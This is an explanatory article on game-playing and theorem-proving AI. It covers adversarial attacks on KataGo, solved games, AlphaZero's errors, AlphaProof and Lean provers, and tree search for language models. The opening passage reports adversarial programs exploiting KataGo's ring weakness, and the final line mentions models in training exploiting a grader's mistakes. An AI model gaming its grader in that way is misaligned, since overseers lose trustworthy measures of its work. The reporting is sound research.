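All three defences fail the first measure, because they make mistakes that an amateur could avoid virtually every time. The training figures include the earlier versions from which each adversary started. The transformer's figure is high mainly because the transformer itself had so little training. The adversary's additional training against it took 409 GPU-days, 73 percent of the GPU time used to train the transformer.

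More search helped much less against the strongest adversaries than it normally does. Each doubling of speed adds about 150 to 250 Elo points, according to an estimate on KataGo's training website. Using 16 times as much search would, at the lower figure, cut an ordinary opponent's score from 75 to about 9 percent, but the large-ring adversary still won 56 percent of its games. The estimate comes from games with only hundreds of visits a move, and search helps less at higher visit counts, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

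The defences helped somewhat. The original adversary won 97 percent of its games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, and no later adversary won as often against a defended network at that number of visits. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network also built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that fewer variations of the attack still worked.

Attacks required more compute mainly when KataGo searched a lot. At 256 visits, the bamboo-joint adversary was winning more than 60 percent of its games after 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended network.

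Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them. Wu describes many kinds of ring, so collecting enough attacks looks difficult unless the network starts to generalise from one kind to another.

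### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since changed its type of network to the transformer. Its developers released official support for transformers in July 2026 and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They began switching self-play to transformers in late August. In September, they wrote that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back, but a transformer is now the highest-rated network on KataGo's website.

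Nobody appears to have published an attack on these transformers or a test of how they handle rings. Their ratings don't show whether they have the weakness, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, which may all share it. The 2024 experiment shows that switching to a transformer is not enough by itself to remove the weakness, but that transformer was a much weaker player and had no training on ring positions.

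The May 2024 network is the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers released a larger convolutional network the same month, but the researchers did not test it, which would have required adapting their software.

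## Solved games and handicap matches: how far superhuman play is from perfect play

KataGo is stronger than any professional in ordinary games of Go, yet it loses to an adversarial program that beginners can beat. Both results are possible because "superhuman" means only that a program plays better than people. The term doesn't specify how close the program comes to perfect play or how badly it can fail in the positions it handles worst.

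| Comparison | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| The program and humans | Matches, ratings and handicap games |
| The program and perfect play | Checking its moves against an exact solution |
| Its average play and its worst play | Looking for positions or opponents that make it fail, for example by training an adversarial policy |

Exact solutions exist only for fairly small games and for the last stages of larger ones.

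### Working backwards from finished games

A chess tablebase stores the exact result of every position with a given set of pieces. To build one, a computer lists all these positions and marks each checkmate as lost for the side to move. It then applies two rules:

- A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
- A position is lost if there are legal moves and every one of them leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

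The computer applies the rules repeatedly until it can mark no more positions as wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the computer has to build the tables for those positions first.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) contrasts chess engines with tablebases. An engine plays strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee that they are perfect, while a tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the answer, as long as few enough pieces remain. Complete tables now cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, which is about 4 × 10^14 positions, or roughly one in 10^30 of all legal chess positions.

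### Proving the result of a whole game

Game theorists distinguish three levels of solution. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position, but not how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves it against any opponent. A strong solution gives the result of perfect play from every position that can arise.

Chomp has a simple ultra-weak solution. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. Suppose the first player starts by removing only the bottom-right square. If that move doesn't win, the opponent has a winning reply. But every move removes the bottom-right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position. The first player can therefore win on any board with more than one square,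 although this argument doesn't identify a winning move.

A weak solution can leave out most of the game tree. To prove that one side can at least draw, a program needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues used this method to prove that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the proof took about 10^14 calculations, or one for every five million positions.

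Othello, in which players capture discs by turning them over, has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that perfect play also leads to a draw. The proof began with the 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as one. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the result of each. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of them that would be enough to prove a draw if the estimates were right.

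To check those 2,587 positions, Takizawa repeated the process further into the game and arrived at about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. A modified version of Edax solved these with alpha-beta search on a computer cluster. All 2,587 predictions were correct. The program searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or one for every 6.6 billion in the game.

Edax's fallible estimates made an exact proof feasible by helping to decide which positions to prove and which moves to try first. The proof doesn't depend on their accuracy, since a wrong estimate would only have meant more work. Much of the computation went into positions where one side already seemed far ahead, because even an obvious advantage had to be proved.

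Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next major game to fall, but thinks this may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

### AlphaZero's method on a solved game

Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four, is small enough for a solver to find the best move in any position. For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and checked 60 of the programs' self-play games.

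In 78.5 percent of cases, the programs chose a move that the solver rated best, but all 60 games contained at least one mistake. The first mistake usually came within the first few moves. In 56 positions reached by random moves, the programs found a best move only 59 percent of the time.

These figures probably understate the quality of play, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so a move that only delays a win can count as a mistake. But many of the errors did affect the result. The games contained 814 positions in which the player to move should have lost, and in 117 of them that player went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage.

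Such errors also affect training, because a network trained on game results would learn to evaluate those 117 lost positions as wins. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, compared AlphaZero's method with a simpler one that trains without tree search. In the simpler method, the network learns to match the best value found by looking one move ahead.

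In Connect Four and Hex on a 7×7 board, the simpler method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero's method, even when AlphaZero used 512 visits a move. When the researchers replaced the values in AlphaZero's search with these, it made fewer errors at every search budget they tried. Search had been correcting only some of the value network's mistakes.

The simpler program's results in play were more mixed. Looking only one move ahead, it lost narrowly to the 512-visit AlphaZero program at Connect Four and beat it comfortably at Hex. In Othello and 9×9 Go, it was weaker than an AlphaZero-style program that searched. More accurate values don't guarantee better play, because playing strength also depends on which positions a program searches.

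These were small programs, and neither group tested them against people. The results show that AlphaZero's method can produce a competent player that is still far from perfect, but not how often the original AlphaZero made mistakes at chess or Go.

### Nim: an easy formula that self-play misses

Nim is a harder test for AlphaZero's method, although the binary rule described earlier solves it completely. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) studies the version in which whoever takes the last match wins. One position in the paper has piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

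| Pile | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s in the column | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

A player wins by leaving an even number of 1s in every column. Here the eights, twos and ones columns are odd, so the winning move must change one digit in each of them, all in the same pile. The move must also make that pile smaller, so it has to remove a 1 from the eights column, and only the pile of 9 has one. Changing the three digits turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the only winning move is to take seven matches from the pile of 9.

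The trained policy network assigned a probability of 97.4 percent to taking eight matches, a losing move. The value network correctly rated the resulting position as almost certainly lost, but the search still did not settle on the winning move, which received about nine of 4,194,304 visits. The game, which starts with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, has only 3,840 positions, so an exhaustive search would have taken far less computation.

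The networks got worse as the number of piles grew.

| Piles | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven piles, the policy network also did little better than chance. Yet the program's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for most of training before levelling off, so it was learning to beat weaker versions of itself without learning the rule that decides the game.

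Nim is difficult for a neural network because of parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Hiding one pile can make the rest of the position useless as evidence of who is winning, whereas the visible pieces on a partly covered chessboard still give some idea. A network that improves by combining partial clues therefore finds few useful ones in Nim.

Two more experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables with a separate entry for each position, the program chose the right move about twice as often in the five-pile game. When they gave each player their own piles, which removes parity from the strategy, the networks learned to play well within ten rounds of training. The programs were small and used at most 100 visits a move in training. Zhou and Riis do not claim that AlphaZero's method could never master Nim.

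Parity can matter in chess too, but search usually handles it. Zhou and Riis describe an endgame that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4 percent and the winning one 20.7 percent, but the search corrected this after a few visits.

A later paper, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024), proved that a restricted type of shallow network can't compute parity for inputs of every size. One way around this is to show the network the previous position as well. If that position had an even number of 1s in every column, the network only has to work out what the opponent changed and make every column even again. With 20 piles, a network that saw both positions learned to do this, while one that saw only the current position did poorly. Both learned from correct answers rather than from self-play.

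The same idea failed in Chomp, where a single move can remove a large block of squares. On a 9×10 board, Kong and colleagues found that showing the network earlier positions reduced its share of correct moves from 61 to 48 percent. Also training it on a solver's answers worked much better. On a 10×11 board, the program then played 60 games without a mistake, but it still chose the wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

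Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game into familiar positions, and an expert if it finds the best move in every position that can arise. Winning matches is evidence only that a player is a champion, and an opponent who can force unfamiliar positions may exploit a champion that is not an expert.

### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

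Full-size chess has no solver, but a forced mate provides an exact answer for a single position. Zhou and Riis give an example from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White could force mate in five moves, but Leela did not find the mate after more than a million visits. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela failed similarly on a composed puzzle, even after searching 60 million positions. In that search, 92.5 percent of the effort went to a capture and only 7.4 percent to the knight check that starts the mate.

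*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to detect a program's errors in positions where nobody knows the correct evaluation. Some changes to a chess position can't affect who should win. If there are no pawns and no castling rights, for example, rotating the board makes no difference. When a program evaluates the two versions differently, at least one of its evaluations must be wrong.

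Leela was tested with 400 visits per position. Its evaluations, like AlphaZero's, run from −1 to +1, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score.

| Evaluations that should agree | Positions tested | Differ by more than 0.1 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
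| Before and after playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Before and after swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In one position from a master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. Once that move was on the board, its estimate fell to zero because the move allowed White to force mate.

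Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also looked for contradictions deliberately, using an algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the disagreement larger. It found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling, so an average error rate can understate what a determined opponent might find.

Failing the test proves that a program is wrong, but a program can pass and still be wrong. For example, KataGo could misjudge a ring of stones in the same way no matter how the board was rotated.

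### What a two-stone handicap measures

Handicap games measure the gap between programs and people better than a series of one-sided defeats. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, starting each with two stones on the board. He lost the first, won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported the final result, citing South Korea's Yonhap news agency, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

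Shin had five hours for each game and then a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had 20 seconds for every move. KataGo also had to stop calculating during Shin's turns, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* (2026), a machine-written news brief from DoNews, reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a model released in 2020.

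The newspaper estimated that the two stones were worth about 17 points, while Guancha put Shin's starting lead in the third game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99 percent. Shin planned to protect his lead. In the second game, he chose a long opening sequence that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided complicated fights.

KataGo had dominated professionals at this handicap, and few observers expected Shin to win the match. But three games are a small sample, and the time limits helped him. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, told the Korea JoongAng Daily, in *Can't stop AI in Go*, that he had lost to AI even with two stones, and had barely won when the AI had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time.

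Chess players use odds games, in which the stronger side starts a piece down, for the same purpose. Specially trained versions of Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight.

A program that gives a handicap of a knight in chess or two stones in Go almost certainly starts in a lost position against a perfect opponent, so minimax gives all its moves the same value and can't help it choose. The exact Hex solver that Boige and colleagues used plays arbitrarily once all its moves lose. KataGo and Leela can still prefer one move to another in such positions, because their estimates come from games between players who make mistakes.

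The match gives little evidence of how far KataGo is from perfect play. A perfect player might be able to give KataGo a handicap too, but nobody knows how large it could be, because Go on the full board is unsolved.

Shin's handicap series also does not measure KataGo's worst play. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Kellin Pelrine had already beaten it with the ring attack, without a handicap in his favour.

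## AlphaProof: guided search in theorem proving

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas nobody can check most of KataGo's moves against an exact answer. Finding the steps of a proof is a search problem. In 1956, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and its proof of one theorem was shorter than the book's.

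The Logic Theorist worked backward from the theorem. To prove B, it could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. Rules of thumb guided the search, because working through all possible proofs in order would have taken far too long. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024, also searches through chains of subgoals, but it uses a trained neural network instead of rules of thumb to guide the search.

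### How a proof becomes a game

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean user normally builds a proof from short commands called tactics. Each tactic changes the list of known facts or the goals still to be proved. When no goals remain, a small core program called the kernel checks the complete proof.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) turned theorem proving into a game that a program like AlphaZero could learn, as they describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

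| | Chess | Proving a theorem in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Pieces on the board | Known facts and open goals |
| Possible moves | About 30 | Any text that Lean can run as a tactic |
| Opponent | Makes every second move | None |
| Result of a move | One new position | One or more subgoals, all of which need proofs |
| End of the game | Checkmate, resignation or a draw | The kernel accepts a complete proof |

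AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it uses, so its training favours short proofs. Because it has no opponent, it never has to commit to a move as a chess program does. It keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any earlier state.

### An and-or tree for a small theorem

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025), a paper on a prover of that name, illustrates the structure of such a search with a small theorem from logic. The theorem is that if P is true and at least one of Q and R is true, then either P and Q are both true, or P and R are both true. A prover might consider three steps.

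| Step | What it leaves to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for "P and Q" | P and Q | Dead end, because Q may be false |
| Aim for "P and R" | P and R | Dead end, because R may be false |
| Split "Q or R" into two cases | The theorem when Q is true, and the theorem when R is true | Works if the prover can prove both cases |

After the split, the prover tries to prove "P and Q" in the first case and "P and R" in the second, and each follows from the known facts. In the tree, the branches from a goal are joined by "or", because the goal needs only one successful step, while the branches from a step are joined by "and", because the step succeeds only if the prover can prove every subgoal it creates.

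Finding a proof is therefore a minimax problem. The prover picks the best step, but that step works only if its hardest subgoal can be proved, as if an opponent had chosen the subgoal. AlphaProof's values count only the steps in the longest branch. In the example, the split takes one step and each case takes two more, so the position before the split is worth −3.

Counting this way encourages even splits. If one split leaves two subgoals of five steps each and another leaves subgoals of one and eight steps, AlphaProof scores them −6 and −9 and favours the first, although the second gives a proof one step shorter in total. At an "and" branch, the search also favours the subgoal that looks hardest, since proving the easy ones is wasted if the hard one can't be proved.

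### How AlphaProof chooses its steps

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion weights. Given the current facts and goals, it suggests tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs. The tree search uses almost the same selection rule as AlphaZero's, but it gives higher values to steps that seem to lead to shorter proofs.

AlphaProof's network writes out a limited number of tactics, because it can't give a probability to every possible tactic as AlphaZero's network does for every legal move. Lean runs each one, and the program discards those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. If the search keeps returning to a state, the network writes more tactics for it. AlphaProof's search can't try a tactic until the network has written it, whereas a low probability in AlphaZero only delays the search from trying a move.

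### Training on 80 million statements

Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Every game of chess can start from the same position, but a prover needs many different statements to practise on, and far too few existed in Lean. To produce more, they trained a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements, including several versions of each.

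Many translations were wrong. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was correct for 60 percent, with accuracy ranging from 81 percent in algebra to 33 percent in combinatorics. But AlphaProof can still practice on a wrong translation, because it is a precise statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

The training system gave AlphaProof one statement at a time and randomly set the goal as a proof or a disproof. It selected new statements and those with mixed results more often, and allowed more search after failures. The network learned from the proofs and disproofs the search found, and the system discarded failed attempts. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, or more than two centuries on a single chip.

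As in AlphaZero, training reduced how much search the program needed. The finished version solved about 30 percent of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

### Training again on one hard problem

When search fails, AlphaProof can train further on the problem itself. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, building on the most promising ones to write more. AlphaProof repeats its usual training on these and the original problem until it proves the original or runs out of time.

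Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on 258 past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

| Computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
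| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Using 360 times as much search added about 11 percentage points on each set. The extra training added another 15 to 17 points, but it used 1,000 times as much compute as the longer search, and the results don't include a search with that much compute. If each doubling of search had kept adding the same number of points, such a search would have added about 12 to 14 more. Extra training may therefore be only modestly better than more search, unless search was already reaching its limit.

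Even with the extra training, AlphaProof solved only 20 percent of the Olympiad combinatorics problems, compared with 76 percent in number theory and 73 percent in algebra. Combinatorics was also the translator's weakest subject in the Olympiad test, so poorer practice material may be part of the reason.

### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, which experts had translated into Lean by hand. For the problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried for up to ten minutes to disprove each one. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 percent to Problem 2, but only 7 percent to Problem 6.

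AlphaProof then proved three of the five, including Problem 6, the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of extra training, while the contestants had four and a half hours for each set of three problems. AlphaProof did not solve the other two, both in combinatorics. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score was 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

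### Step-by-step provers and whole-proof provers

HyperTree Proof Search, a neural prover that Guillaume Lample and colleagues published in 2022, used an and-or tree before AlphaProof did. It solved 41 percent of miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems. AlphaProof solved 96 percent of a corrected version of the set with two TPU-minutes of search. The idea of the tree had changed little, so most of this improvement probably came from better networks and much more training.

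Harmonic's Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, a year after AlphaProof's silver, with formal proofs of five of the six problems. Like AlphaProof, it searches one step at a time, using a network with more than 200 billion weights. Before searching, however, it writes an informal proof, breaks it into short lemmas (intermediate results) and translates them into Lean. It then searches for a proof of each lemma. If the main theorem remains unproved, it marks which lemmas it proved, revises the list and tries again.

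The plan can contain mistakes. On one Olympiad problem, Aristotle's informal argument confused sequences that decrease at some point with sequences that always decrease. The program corrected the error when it translated the argument into Lean, and kept the useful idea.

Other provers write a complete proof at once instead of building a tree of steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how one of them, Kimina-Prover, mixes ordinary-language reasoning with pieces of Lean code. ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes a whole proof, then uses Lean's error messages to revise it until Lean accepts it. It also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. According to *Aristotle*, the lead on other tests had alternated between the two approaches over the previous two years.

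On the Putnam problems in the table above, Kimina-Prover solved 1.6 percent, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which also mixes informal reasoning with Lean code, solved 5.3 percent. AlphaProof solved 27.9 percent with two TPU-minutes. Tree search may explain its higher score, but the programs also differed in their networks, training and computing budgets, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

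Step-by-step search has also done worse than other methods in similar comparisons. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system, built for long formalisation projects, that translated the proofs in two research papers into Lean. Given the same material, Aristotle ran for more than 40 hours on one paper and left two gaps in the hardest part of the argument. It ran for more than 24 hours on the other without proving the main theorem.

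### How much the tree search adds

A clean test of tree search would run the same prover with and without it, on the same budget. Hubert and colleagues varied the amount of search but never turned it off. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing two provers that used the same language model, the same version of Lean and at most $3 per problem.

One was an agent that led the public ranking on Putnam problems. It keeps the whole attempt in a single conversation with the model. The other, LEVER, builds an and-or graph. The language model predicts how much work each open goal will take to prove, and LEVER works on the partial proof with the least predicted work left. It adds up the predictions for the subgoals instead of using only the largest, because it has to prove them all.

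| Prover | Problems solved (of 80) | Average cost | Text read per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversation | 80.0% | $1.44 | 42.0 million tokens |
| LEVER | 96.3% | $0.95 | 17.9 million tokens |

Tokens are words or parts of words. The costs assume the same discount for both provers on re-reading earlier text. At the actual prices, LEVER's advantage was smaller, 96 percent against 86 percent, at a 16 percent lower cost.

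Jain and colleagues credit the savings to shorter conversations. LEVER reads only what it needs for the current subgoal, while the other agent keeps the entire attempt in its context at every turn. LEVER can also reject a plan before starting on it if its predicted cost is too high, but this rarely happened. The experiment therefore supports dividing a proof into subgoals much more than it supports choosing between branches by their estimated value, the method that made search so powerful in chess and Go.

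### General models in 2026

By late 2026, general-purpose language models were proving many new theorems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), mathematicians who work with Lean, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", both formally and informally.

Some of these results cost very little. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* reports that the best language model tested settled 147 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with a budget of $50 per attempt. An earlier DeepMind system had settled 44. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent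 that much on without success.

In October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Around 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians who use Lean.

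These results show that a program can prove new theorems without anyone building it an explicit tree of proof steps, but not that it can do so without search. A model that reasons at length before answering can try and abandon many approaches after a single prompt, and OpenAI's model had thousands of problems to succeed or fail on. A tree may still help a program find proofs more efficiently, as LEVER's subgoals did, but by 2026 it was one of several ways to organise the search.

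### What an exact checker can and cannot fix

AlphaProof's network can misjudge a proof as badly as KataGo's misjudges a ring of stones, but AlphaProof doesn't treat the network's estimate as a result. It searches until it finds a complete proof or disproof that the kernel accepts, or until its budget runs out. An overconfident estimate therefore wastes time but can't cause a false statement to be accepted as proved. For the same reason, errors in Edax's estimates couldn't make Takizawa's solution of Othello wrong.

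A formal check can make a difference. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers in its October release because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

The guarantee covers only the statement written in Lean, which may not be the one the mathematician intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept no proof of that statement, but a different mistake could make a hard conjecture easy to prove. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper.

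Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and Xena describes an attempt to compile it that ran out of memory. It compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had at least one bug that affected its soundness, meaning its guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. These risks are much narrower than the risk of trusting a network's estimate, and people can reduce them by reading the theorem's statement and repeating the check.

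Lean checks only the proofs it receives, so it can't help when the search misses a proof. Suppose a proof needs three unusual steps, and the network proposes each one once in every 1,000 attempts. If the search samples 100 tactics at each of the three states, it has about a 10 percent chance of finding each step and less than one chance in 1,000 of finding all three.

Training can preserve this kind of blind spot. AlphaProof's network learns from proofs that the search has found, so a type of argument the search never finds stays improbable, like a move that AlphaZero never visits. Extra training on variants of a problem can help, because easier variants can lead the network to the missing steps, but this requires a way to produce the right variants.

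A failed search also reveals very little, because the statement may be false or may have a short proof that the network was unlikely to write. AlphaProof's attempts at disproof settle some of these cases. In mathematics, open problems can expose a blind spot without an adversary, because a problem usually stays open only if the familiar approaches have failed. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's papers contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, fewer than one in ten of those the model had received.

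## Language models: guided search in step-by-step reasoning

Lean can check a formal proof, but most reasoning is in ordinary words, and no program can confirm that every step is right. Language models also reason in words, writing one token at a time. They do better on hard problems when they write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Researchers have tried to improve on a single chain by searching over possible steps, much as AlphaZero searches over moves.

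| AlphaZero at chess | A language model solving a problem |
|---|---|
| Position | The problem and the steps written so far |
| Move | The next step, such as an equation or a sentence |
| Policy network | The language model, which proposes next steps |
| Value network | A grader, which estimates whether the steps so far can lead to a right answer |
| Rules of the game | Usually nothing |

The biggest difference is the lack of rules. AlphaZero can always determine from the rules of the game which moves are legal and who has won, while a search over text usually has only the grader's estimate. The grader is often a second language model. Some graders score only finished solutions, and others, called process reward models or step graders, score each step.

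### A small tree of arithmetic

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, applied this kind of search to GPT-4, a leading model at the time. They took the idea of problem solving as search through a tree from Newell, Shaw and Simon. One of their tests was the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose three first steps. It also acts as the grader, judging whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. (The verdicts here are invented.)

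| First step | Numbers left | Verdict | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure | Keeps it |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Maybe | Keeps it |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible | Drops it |

From 4, 4 and 10, the model might try 4 + 4 = 8, but the remaining 8 and 10 can't make 24. It might also try 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. The second row also leads to a solution, because 9 − 3 = 6 leaves 4 and 6 again. The search could therefore still succeed if the model wrongly rejected one of the first two rows, but not if it rejected both, which is the usual risk of forward pruning.

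Yao and colleagues tested the method on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping the best partial solution at each step | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping the best five | 74% |

About 60 percent of the single chains had already failed after the first step, but the model continued them anyway.

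The game suits tree search unusually well. With four operations for each pair of numbers, there are 24 possible first steps, 12 second steps and 4 last steps. That makes 1,152 sequences, which an ordinary program could check in an instant. The grader also has to look only a step or two ahead. Most problems stated in words have far more possible steps, and whether a solution will work is much harder to judge early on.

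### rStar-Math: AlphaZero's training loop with small models

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed AlphaZero more closely by training both the policy and the grader on the results of their own searches. It used small language models, which made it practical to run many searches. The policy model wrote each step as a sentence with a piece of Python code, and the search discarded any step whose code failed to run. This removes some errors, but code can run and still calculate the wrong thing.

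During training, MCTS followed many lines of reasoning to a final answer, scoring each +1 if its answer matched the known one and −1 otherwise. Steps that often led to right answers got high scores. Guan and colleagues considered these scores too imprecise to use as exact targets for the grader, so they trained it to rank the two highest-scoring next steps from a given point above the two lowest-scoring ones. They ran four rounds of this on 747,000 problems, each time using the stronger models from the round before.

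The method raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 58.8 to 90.0 percent. The model also solved 8 of 15 problems (53.3 percent) from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 85.5 percent on MATH and 44.6 percent on AIME. Most of the gain on MATH required little search at answer time. The model scored 89.4 percent with 8 search trajectories per problem, and increasing the number to 64 added only 0.6 points.

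### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

Also in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes one of the first openly documented reasoning models. The company had tried and abandoned both MCTS and step graders.

One problem was the number of possible continuations. Ten plies of chess with 30 legal moves each allow about 6 × 10^14 move sequences, while ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10^50 texts. DeepSeek's researchers limited how many continuations the search could add at each point, but it then tended to get stuck on options that looked good only compared with nearby alternatives.

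The other problem was the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its errors affect everything that follows. DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to train one that could judge small steps. AlphaGo's value network had improved round by round along with its play, but they could not reproduce this with text.

The researchers had three objections to step graders in large-scale training:

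- In general reasoning, it is often unclear what counts as one step.
- Automatic labels for whether a step is correct may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- The model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and retraining the grader is expensive.

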